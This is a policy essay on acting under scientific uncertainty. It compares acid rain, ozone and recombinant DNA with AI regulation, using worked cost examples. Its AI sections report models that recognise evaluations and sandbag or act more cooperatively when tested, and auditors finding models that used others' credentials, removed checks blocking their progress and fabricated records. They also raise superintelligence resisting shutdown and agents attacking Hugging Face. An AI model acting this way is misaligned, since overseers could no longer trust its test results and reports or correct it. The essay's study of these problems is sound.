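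200 − 170 × 0.1 + 120 × 0.1 = 195

The legislature expected a cost of 76, compared with 150 for banning the technology at the start. A second clean result from a study with the same flaw would lower the legislature's estimate to 1.2 per cent, even though it would be as uninformative as the first.

Only part of the fall in the ozone estimates was a mistake. Oppenheimer and his colleagues point out that the figure of 2–4 per cent assumed emissions would stay at their 1980 level, which boycotts and early restrictions had lowered, and that scientists knew the figure would rise if emissions grew again. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) also stressed in its 1985 assessment that the predictions depended strongly on what happened to other gases such as methane. A legislator who read only the headline number would have missed these caveats. The early restrictions also weakened the case for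 further ones, because they lowered the forecast and public concern eased once governments had acted.

Crutzen and Oppenheimer suggest in *Learning about ozone depletion* (2008) that science is most likely to mislead policy when researchers combine limited observations with simplified models of a complex system. Observations can correct a model only if people take them seriously. American and Japanese satellites had measured the low ozone over Antarctica, but engineers had programmed their computers to reject readings far below the models' predictions. The British group hesitated to publish because its results seemed too hard to believe. Then the British government, which opposed controls, stopped paying for the Antarctic work. The American chemical manufacturers' association paid instead because its members wanted the question settled either way.

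### The Montreal Protocol

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had shown that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The treaty covered eight chemicals. It required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century and to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals found in fire extinguishers. It also set up international expert panels to review the science, technology and economics periodically, so that governments could change the controls as they learned more.

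Scientists were flying instruments over Antarctica while the negotiators met. About two weeks after the signing, they announced high chlorine levels and the worst seasonal ozone loss yet. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also declined over the populated northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986, and that CFCs and halons were responsible. Merely holding chlorine at its existing level would have made the Antarctic loss permanent, so the treaty's cuts were not enough. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out the main CFCs, and they later extended the controls to more than 90 chemicals.

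The ozone layer is the best of the three cases for staged commitment. Governments took a first step they could defend on weak evidence, kept studying the problem, and took a larger step once they had stronger evidence. The first step also shortened the lead time for the second, because companies now knew that the market for CFCs would shrink. Four months after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, several hundred industry representatives went to a trade fair in Washington for CFC substitutes. AT&T announced that a product made from citrus fruit could replace one CFC for cleaning circuit boards.

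Historians disagree about how much the ozone hole contributed to the treaty itself. Oppenheimer and his colleagues list three studies that call it a key factor and two, including Benedick's, that do not. If the hole was decisive, the treaty is weaker evidence that governments will act on theory alone. But historians agree that the later findings sped up the phase-out.

Benedick reports that industry found solutions sooner and more cheaply than forecast. Acid rain controls also cost a fraction of what people had predicted, according to the White House's *Acid Rain Program Benefiting Environment, Human Health*. Overestimating the cost of a ban can change whether it is worth studying first. In the base example, a ban costs 150 and is justified when the probability of danger is above 15 per cent. If the ban would really cost 50, it is justified above 5 per cent. A clean study leaves a 5.3 per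 cent chance of danger, so the ban would be justified even then, and the study would be worth nothing instead of 74.

More research on the danger would not have revealed the lower cost, because much of the saving came from companies that started looking for substitutes only when they had to. A moderate first restriction can therefore produce information about the remedy that waiting cannot. But cost forecasts can also be too low. Oppenheimer and his colleagues note that the US Atomic Energy Commission's early forecasts underestimated the running costs of future nuclear plants by a factor of five.

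CFCs released in the 13 years between Molina and Rowland's warning and the treaty did lasting damage, because some remain in the atmosphere for more than a century. If a gas lasts 100 years on average, about 61 per cent of what people release this year will still be there in 50 years, whatever they do afterwards. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (2021) calculates that an immediate worldwide response, using chemicals and technology available in the mid-1970s, would have led to a smaller ozone hole and an earlier recovery. That calculation has the benefit of hindsight, since we now know the warning was right. The same source cites work showing that, without the treaty, ozone would have been severely depleted worldwide by the middle of this century, so acting late was still far better than not acting. Full recovery over Antarctica is expected in the second half of the century,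 according to Serious Science's *Biosphere — Climate Interactions*.

### Recombinant DNA

The biologists restricted their experiments before researching the risks. In the early 1970s, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen found a way to join DNA from different organisms, producing *recombinant DNA*. Researchers often put such DNA into E. coli, a common laboratory bacterium. One fear at the time, according to The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?*, was that an altered strain might transmit cancer.

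In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop some recombinant DNA experiments until an international meeting had assessed the hazards. The request covered only the most dangerous ones, according to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that the moratorium was "universally observed".

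The recombinant DNA moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced it with rules on how to contain the organisms and which experiments to put off. NIH documents show that a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, met immediately afterwards and recommended using the conference's conclusions for the time being. NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. On the same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a complete ban, which would have stopped the research at Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

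NIH relaxed the rules over the following years as laboratories gained experience and the dangers did not appear. By about 1982 only traces of them remained, and NIH had left those to local institutions. This account comes from the ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH committee and wrote the foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, NIH director from 1975 to 1981. Walters estimates that the episode delayed the research by two or three years at most.

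He blames the slow relaxation more on the lack of a process for revising the rules than on their initial strictness. Without such a process, a proposal to loosen the 1976 guidelines could look like an attempt to break them. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, an organiser of Asilomar, was complaining that NIH was relaxing the guidelines too slowly. The Montreal Protocol, with its regular reviews, avoided this problem.

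Fredrickson argues that the rules limited experiments so severely that they also made it harder to find out how large the risks were. A complete ban would have made this worse. The biologists let much of the work resume in contained laboratories, and that work produced the evidence that justified relaxing the rules. The scientists who warned about mirror life, by contrast, want to stop before anybody makes the organism.

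Although the moratorium proved to be a false alarm, it was defensible because in 1974 nobody had a firm basis for estimating the harm, and an organism that spread might have been impossible to recall. Walters considers it prudent for this reason. He may be biased, since he sat on the committee that applied it, but by his account it was short enough that even a fairly small chance of an irreversible outbreak could have justified the delay.

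### What differed between the cases

| | Acid rain | Ozone layer | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response | Research programme, 1980 | Limits on aerosols, 1978 | Moratorium, 1974 |
| Main restriction | 1990 law | 1987 treaty | 1976 guidelines |
| Later change | More research on the controls | Faster and wider cuts | Relaxation by about 1982 |
| Who had to comply | Electricity companies | Chemical makers and users worldwide | Mostly scientists with federal grants |
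| Could people study the danger without adding to it? | Yes | Yes | Only in part |

The cases differ in more than the order of research and restriction, and that order may not explain the results. The biologists could stop within weeks because they were a small group who mostly depended on the same funders. NIH could also punish a breach. When Martin Cline of the University of California tried an unauthorised treatment with recombinant DNA on two patients in 1980, he lost some of his grants. Electricity companies faced no comparable pressure to give up coal, and a voluntary moratorium on power stations would probably have failed however early somebody proposed it.

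The harms also differed in how long they would last after emissions stopped. Sulphur dioxide leaves the air within days or weeks, although lakes may take years to recover. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so a year of delay in restricting them committed the world to much more future damage than the effects at the time suggested. This was a good reason to restrict CFCs on weaker evidence, and would have been one even if governments had known as much about ozone in 1974 as they knew about acid rain in 1980.

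We also cannot observe what would have happened under the other policy. Without NAPAP to point to, Congress might have cut sulphur emissions in 1983, or it might have waited until 1995. If the NIH had set looser rules, it might have lost control of the issue to Congress or city councils, which might then have kept the research under tighter rules for longer.

Famous cases are also a biased sample. In *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency found many cases in which regulators ignored a warning and serious harm followed. It recognised that too much restriction can also do harm, but a collection of late lessons will naturally contain more disasters than false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 scientific warnings are right. If historians write about eight of those 10 and three of the other 90, then eight of the 11 famous warnings, or 73 per cent, were right. Someone who learned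 only from the histories would restrict far too readily. A fairer test would follow up every warning that scientists published in a given year, such as 1975, including those now forgotten.

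## AI: gathering evidence before restricting deployment

Congress could spend ten years studying acid rain because the chemistry of sulphur stayed the same. AI systems gain new abilities every few months, so a study of them can be out of date before anybody acts on it.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work or do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm before it arrives. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which recommends no particular policy.

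Some evidence arrives slowly because the science is immature. Researchers often cannot trace why a model gave a particular answer, and test results do not reliably predict how it will behave in use. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about the same on standard tests as more reliable models.

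Other evidence is available only to the developers, including what data they used, what went wrong during training and how their unreleased systems performed. Outsiders can't check by building their own copy of a leading model, because developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The evidence also becomes outdated quickly. Bengio and colleagues drew on research published before December 2025. A year later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that assessments of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*.

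### Policies that produce evidence

The dilemma is less severe if governments can do something between banning a technology and leaving it alone. In 2025 Rishi Bommasani and other AI and policy researchers proposed that governments use policy to gather evidence faster. Governments would encourage developers to test models with outside help before release, require large companies to publish more about their safety practices, and monitor the harm models cause once people are using them.

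They also proposed a "safe harbor" that would legally protect independent researchers who follow agreed rules and report what they find responsibly. Researchers often have to break through a model's safeguards to find out how easily somebody could misuse it. This violates most companies' terms of service, so researchers risk losing access or being sued.

Two of their other ideas fit staged commitment closely. One is to strengthen defences that would be worth having even if AI added no danger, such as more secure software. The other is to agree in advance which evidence would lead to which response. People may be able to do this even if they disagree about whether a danger will appear.

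An earlier version of the proposal, from 2024, stated that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. In reply, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argued that too high a standard makes it harder to collect the evidence it demands. Companies decide what to reveal. For example, when Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Some harms are also hard to measure, and others give no warning, as when the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after nine successful missions.

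Casper and colleagues also pointed to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which had called for more research to delay regulation. They noted that five of the 2024 proposal's 17 authors had company ties that it did not disclose. The 2025 version lists such ties.

Casper and colleagues' main contribution is to distinguish two kinds of rule. *Process regulation* governs how developers work, for example by making them document their tests, while *substantive regulation* limits what they may do with their systems. In the food industry, requiring a nutrition label is a process rule and banning an ingredient is a substantive one. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they consider the same ignorance a reason to adopt process rules now, and they list 15 process rules, including registering models, reporting incidents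 and paying for outside risk assessments. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15, while Britain and the United States had adopted only one, a government AI institute.

The two groups disagree less than their argument suggests. Both want compulsory disclosure before anyone has proved that AI is dangerous, and the 2025 proposal no longer contains the phrase about a high standard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also asks governments to make leading developers report more. The remaining disagreement is about politics. A legislature asked for more evidence may set up the means to collect it or use the request as a reason to wait, as critics say happened with acid rain.

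Neither group says how probable a danger must be to justify a restriction. In the base example the threshold was 15 per cent, and with a loss ten times as large it was 1.5 per cent, both far short of proof. A high standard of evidence makes sense for restrictions that cost a lot compared with the harm they would prevent, but not for every restriction.

### What each step reveals and costs

"Gathering evidence" can mean several things, which differ in what they reveal and who pays for them.

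| Step | What it can reveal | Main costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding research | How models work, and better ways to test and control them | Public money, and some results that also speed up AI | What companies know about their unreleased systems |
| Compelling disclosure | Companies' safety plans, test results and incidents | Paperwork, legal exposure and the risk of leaking secrets | Dangers the company never looked for |
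| Independent testing | Dangerous abilities, and whether a company's claims hold up | Skilled staff, access to models and time before release | Harms that appear only in wide use |
| Restricting deployment | How the technology behaves in the uses still allowed | Lost benefits, and ground lost to rivals | Effects of the uses the restriction prevents |

Disclosure is the cheapest step for a company that already tests its models carefully, but it can backfire. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. If a law makes companies publish the dangers they know about but doesn't make them look for any, their safest course is to learn less about those dangers. Disclosure rules should therefore require companies to assess their models and publish the results.

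Independent testers need access to a model, which a company can refuse unless the law requires it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports in September that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) would not be able to test the two companies' new models. By December AISI had tested an early version of one of OpenAI's latest models, but the companies could still decide when to grant access. Governments can also withhold information. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, reported that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but would not publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot judge the quality of its tests, and the public would have less trust in restrictions triggered by their results.

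A restriction can be partial, like the limited release that Guerreiro and colleagues recommended. The method of release also matters, because a company can withdraw a model that customers reach through its own servers. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall an *open-weight* model, one whose weights (its internal numerical values) anyone can download, and that its safeguards are easier to remove. A government could reasonably ask for much stronger evidence of safety before a company publishes a model's weights than before it sells access to the model.

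### Where current laws stand

Most laws governing advanced AI deal with disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

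Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act leaves the Commission to judge when the evidence justifies a recall.

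The United States has no national law of this kind. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 1 December 2026) described a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would cover risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models. Her party had just won majorities in both houses.

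The dispute over the bill is mostly about state laws. As introduced in July, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). An earlier House draft, reported in June, would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). A freeze on new state rules is also a commitment under uncertainty. If evidence of danger arrived in the first year, the states could not respond for another two unless Congress changed the law.

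Fiefia's own experience shows that evidence-gathering laws can be hard to pass. His bill would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. Then the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the state Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. Casper and colleagues called the cost of some process rules practically negligible, but low cost was not enough to get this bill passed.

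One reason for such opposition is the expense of following many different state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions and that $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate is little help in judging the cost of a single disclosure law. A more convincing complaint is that small firms could struggle to follow 50 sets of rules, but a threshold that exempts small developers, like the one in Fiefia's bill, would address much of that problem.

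### When models recognise a test

Disclosure and testing help with staged commitment only if the results can show when to take the next step. One difficulty is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways this can make a model look safer than it is. The model may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities (*sandbagging*), or it may behave more cooperatively than it would in real use.

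*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, March 2026) reports that models' awareness of being evaluated had already influenced the results of tests of their behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, could not fully complete its assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for this reason, according to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*. Researchers usually look for such awareness in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, so they miss it when the model recognises a test without writing that it has. Anthropic acknowledged in a 2026 risk report that its models may recognise evaluations more often than its researchers can detect, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

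In the base example, the study catches 80 per cent of dangers. Suppose half of the dangerous systems it would have caught recognise the test and behave well. The detection rate falls to 40 per cent, and the earlier formula gives the expected cost of following the study:

200 − 170 × 0.4 + 120 × 0.1 = 144

Banning immediately costs 150, so the study is now worth 6 instead of 74. After a clean result, the probability of danger is 14 per cent, just below the level that justifies a ban, but a legislature that trusted the published detection rate would think it was 5 per cent.

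Safety tests can also make models look worse than they are in real use. In November 2026 Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a comparison of how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. In 57 to 84 per cent of test cases the models wrote that they were being evaluated, compared with 5 to 24 per cent of real ones.

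Success depended most on how a model interpreted the test's purpose. When it correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61 per cent of the time. When it mistook the test for one about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, it succeeded only 23 per cent of the time, perhaps because it treated the warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample. But if their result holds more widely, tests can produce false alarms as well as miss dangers, so a regulator cannot correct for the problem by assuming that every model is worse than its test results suggest.

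Tests of a model's ability are more reliable when the model succeeds than when it fails. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, whether or not it believed it was being tested. If it fails, it may lack the ability, be deliberately underperforming, or need better tools. Test results are therefore better grounds for imposing a restriction than for lifting one. This is a problem for a policy of restricting first, because lifting the restriction requires convincing evidence of safety.

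Evidence from real use avoids some of these problems. Infobae reports that OpenAI also monitors its models during training and use, and runs automated auditors that search for failures. The auditors found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records. Incident reports give regulators similar evidence from ordinary use. But much of this evidence arrives only after a company has started to use the model.

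### When models outgrow the test

A test also stops being informative once every new model passes it. AISI spent five months building its hardest simulated cyberattack, which it expected to use for several months. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved the simulation in just over five hours, the first time AISI used it. The simulation had no human defenders, and AISI tested the model without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public version, so the result did not show that customers could do the same. AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". TRT Haber reports that OpenAI had been selling access to the model for two weeks by the time AISI published them.

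METR has run into the same limit. It measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes on half its attempts. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Its tests could still show that a model had passed a trigger of 10 hours, but could not distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200.

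This matters because a trigger has to come well before the danger. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. If time horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the right level for a trigger is

trigger = dangerous level / 2^(lead time / doubling time)

Suppose a regulator believes that models become dangerous once they can do tasks that take a person 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. If the time horizon doubles every four months and a restriction takes two years to pass and enforce, the horizon will double six times before the restriction takes effect. The regulator would therefore have to start when the horizon reaches 1,000/64, or about 16 hours, which is at the limit of METR's tests. In January 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled every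 89 days since 2024. At that rate, the regulator would have to start at about 3.4 hours, which leading models had passed by the end of 2025.

A legislature can set a later trigger if it passes the law in advance, so that only the decision to apply it remains. If that decision took four months to carry out, the time horizon would double once in that period, and the trigger could be set at 500 hours. Regulators would then be much less likely to restrict a model that was still far from dangerous. But no test can yet measure a horizon of 500 hours, so faster legal powers would also require better tests. The calculation also uses time horizon as a measure of danger, which is only partly accurate, because some models may do long tasks harmlessly and others could do serious damage with short ones.

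Some laws avoid the problem by using the amount of computation used to train a model, which a regulator can check without relying on the model's behaviour. The FRONTIER Act would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Bengio and colleagues note that such thresholds are becoming less reliable, because developers now also improve models by giving them more computation when they answer questions. This matters little for a disclosure rule, because the worst result of a badly placed threshold is usually unnecessary paperwork or a missing report. A ban based on the same threshold could stop a useful model and allow a more dangerous one.

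### The case for restricting first

Some people conclude that developers should stop before they build the most dangerous systems. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing AI that would greatly outperform people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

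Supporters of this position argue that a superintelligent system would be unlike other technologies because people might be unable to correct a mistake. The system could resist being shut down, and it would be better than people at planning how to do so. There may be no small accident to learn from, since weaker systems that cannot escape control do not show whether stronger ones would stay under control. Supporters also think the companies taking the risk should have to show that it is acceptable, as a drug company must before selling a new medicine.

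Under the statement's prohibition, society could keep using current AI systems and many improvements on them. It would give up only the benefits that require superintelligence, and only while the prohibition lasted. Even a small probability of human extinction could justify that loss.

Supporters also know that one country acting alone might achieve little, so some have proposed treaties. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of superintelligence, drafted one in November 2025. Under the draft, countries led by the United States and China would limit the size of the largest training runs and track the chips needed for them. Inspectors can count chips, which are physical objects that few companies make, whereas a model is a file that somebody can copy.

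The measurement problem also affects the prohibition. Officials must draw the line below superintelligence to ban it before it exists, and tests that cannot distinguish a 20-hour model from a 200-hour one are a poor way to find that line. A treaty could instead set a low limit on computation, though this would block some harmless research. The conditions for lifting the prohibition are also vague, because the statement does not specify how much agreement would count as a consensus. As with mirror life, the prohibition could become permanent if the evidence needed to lift it is too dangerous to collect.

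### The case against early restriction

Restricting AI early would deprive some people of its benefits, which Bengio and colleagues say already extend to healthcare, research and education. This is a stronger argument against broad restrictions on current systems, whose benefits people can already see, than against a ban on a kind of AI that nobody has built.

Critics also doubt that legislators know enough to write good restrictions. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California AI safety bill in 2024, he wrote that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill argued that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. A year later Newsom signed the disclosure law. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers quoted by Casper and colleagues, go further and consider it meaningless to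 estimate the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI because there are no past cases to check the estimates against.

Estimates of the risk are unreliable, but allowing a technology still depends on a judgement about that risk, even if nobody writes down a number. In the base example, a legislature that allows the technology is acting as if the chance of danger were below 15 per cent. Poor estimates are a good reason to prefer measures that would be worthwhile across a wide range of probabilities, and disclosure rules are more likely to meet that test than either a ban or a promise not to regulate.

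A badly aimed rule does less damage if legislators can fix it. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one based on notices, before any court had ruled on challenges to the original. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, complained that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements, Broadband Breakfast reports. The change shows that a restriction need not be permanent, but also that political and legal pressure can loosen a rule without new evidence that the technology is safe.

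The most difficult objection is that rivals will continue. Suppose the ban in the base example stops domestic companies, but companies abroad would still cause 30 per cent of the expected loss of 200. The ban then costs

150 + 0.3 × 200 = 210

This is more than the 200 it would cost to allow the technology. A treaty that cut the foreign share to 10 per cent would reduce the cost to 170 and make the ban worthwhile again. If the country's caution also gave less careful rivals the lead, even fewer bans would be worthwhile.

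How well a national ban protects a country depends on whether the harm can cross borders. If AI agents might black out a country's electricity grid, that country can protect itself by keeping them off its own grid, whatever its neighbours do. A national ban protects people much less if the danger is a cross-border cyberattack or a system that escapes human control. Critics who cite foreign competition against every restriction therefore overstate their case, as do campaigners who expect a national ban to prevent a global catastrophe.

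### Building the means to slow down

A government can also prepare to slow AI development without committing to it. It could pass a law that allows a regulator to halt a release, train inspectors, find ways to verify where the largest collections of chips are, and discuss with other governments how to slow down together. The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* is best understood as a proposal to build such means of slowing down before deciding whether to use them. Lau and colleagues describe a similar step in a plan from the Leadership Now Project, a group of American business leaders. The plan would give the government authority to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

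People who disagree about the danger could all support preparing a restriction without imposing it yet. Those who think a catastrophe is likely would get a restriction that could take effect within months instead of years. Those who think it unlikely would avoid an immediate ban and have less reason to fear a hasty one, since a government that can act quickly can wait for better evidence. Inspectors and chip records, unlike a draft law, would also produce evidence in the meantime.

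Opponents of regulation may reply that officials who have a power will find reasons to use it. Casper and colleagues answer a similar objection to disclosure rules by pointing out that people would still have to consider the evidence and decide on any later restriction. This answer is less reassuring when applied to a power to halt deployment, because a government could use that power to punish a company it disliked or to favour a competitor. The law could reduce this danger by naming the evidence that justifies a halt, letting companies appeal to a court and making each halt expire unless the regulator renews it.

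Supporters of restricting first worry that companies will keep building more powerful systems during the years it takes to prepare. Verification between countries may take longest, because each government has to trust inspections that it does not control. If verification takes five years to set up and dangerous systems arrive in three, it will not be ready in time. A temporary cap on the largest training runs would give inspectors time to start work, but it would impose part of the restriction before the evidence for it was complete.

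## AI: whether warning signs lead to action

The value of a staged plan depends on follow-through, the probability that people act once the trigger is met. A legal power to halt an AI system, or a company's promise to stop one, protects nobody if the people responsible see the evidence and decide to wait.

### If-then commitments

Specific promises can make warning signs more likely to lead to action. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes developers promising to have certain protections in place if an AI model has a certain capability, and to delay deployment or development until they do.

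His main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on weapons. He sets the "tripwire" at the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. If a model can do this, its developer may release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal its weights. A developer that can't do both should neither release the model nor keep it.

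The test is harder to write. Ideally, researchers would give novices basic equipment and the model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a group that had only textbooks and search engines. Nobody can run that experiment safely, so Karnofsky lists substitutes. Volunteers can attempt similar laboratory work with a less dangerous pathogen. A human expert can play the part of a future model to show where novices most need help, and researchers can build quick tests from the transcripts. In the cheapest test, which was also the most common when he wrote, researchers ask the model questions about biology and chemistry.

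Answering questions is easier than guiding someone through making a weapon, so a model that answers badly is probably far from the tripwire, though one that answers well may be too. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer that makes the protections compulsory once tests suggest the capability is near. This causes more false alarms but leaves time to prepare.

People who disagree about when the danger will arrive can make the same commitment, because anyone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay for little more than testing. A company also learns from the commitment what to prepare, which can shorten the lead time.

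Karnofsky doubted that voluntary promises would, in the long run, stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he wanted regulation to follow them. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

### The companies' versions

By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published frameworks of this kind, and 16 companies had jointly pledged to do so. The 16 also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance.

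OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main triggers. If a model reaches the High capability level, OpenAI will not deploy it until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must also sufficiently minimize the risks during development, whether or not it plans a release. A model is Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

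Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set required protections for different levels of AI capability and committed the company to a pause if the protections weren't ready. Google DeepMind's first framework named the dangerous capabilities but let the company choose protections case by case, so a model reaching one of those capabilities did not commit the company to any particular response.

Even when a trigger is clear, somebody has to decide whether the protections are good enough. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. The leaders who can reject the recommendation are also accountable for any losses from a delay.

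### How much follow-through is enough

In the base example, a ban costs 150 and the loss is 1,000. The study has a 16 per cent chance of raising a real alarm and an 8 per cent chance of raising a false one. Let f be the follow-through, and suppose it is the same for both. The expected cost of studying first then has these parts:

cost of bans after an alarm = f × 0.24 × 150 = 36f

loss when nobody acts on a real alarm = (1 − f) × 0.16 × 1,000 = 160 − 160f

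loss from dangers the study misses = 0.04 × 1,000 = 40

total = 200 − 124f

An immediate ban costs 150, so studying first is better only if 124f is more than 50, or f is above about 40 per cent. If f is zero, studying first costs 200, the same as allowing the technology without a study. At the 40 per cent threshold, the two plans cost the same on average, but studying first leaves a 14 per cent chance of the loss, while an immediate ban leaves none.

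The threshold moves a long way when one assumption changes:

| Case | Follow-through needed for studying first to beat trying to ban now |
|---|---|
| Base example | 40% |
| A ban after the study prevents only 80% of the loss | 54% |
| The loss is 2,000 | 88% |
| A ban proposed today has a 50% chance of passing | 20% |

Follow-through matters more when the loss is larger, because ignoring an alarm does more harm. The last row allows for the chance that a ban proposed today would fail, since a legislature too timid to act on an alarm may also be too timid to pass a ban without one. Critics of studying first often leave this out, comparing a study that politicians might ignore with a ban that they would certainly pass. If g is the chance that a ban proposed today would pass, proposing it has an expected cost of 200 − 50g, and studying first is better if f is above 0.4g.

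### The fire-alarm argument

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that no signal would create shared agreement to act. He began with a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky's view was that the students were reluctant to look foolish in front of people who seemed calm.

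Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?* reproduces a passage in which Yudkowsky points out that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. People leave when they hear an alarm because they know everybody else has heard it too, so leaving won't embarrass them. Yudkowsky thought there would be plenty of signs that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was coming, but no shared signal that would let people act on them without embarrassment. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and he flew two years later. Yudkowsky expected experts to keep disagreeing about what each advance meant until it was too late to prepare.

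Events since then support part of his argument. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, making art and driving as achievements that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI systems have managed all of them, but there is still no general agreement that AGI is close. It also distinguishes a fire alarm from a "warning shot", such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 nearly fit that description, and people still disagreed about whether development should slow down.

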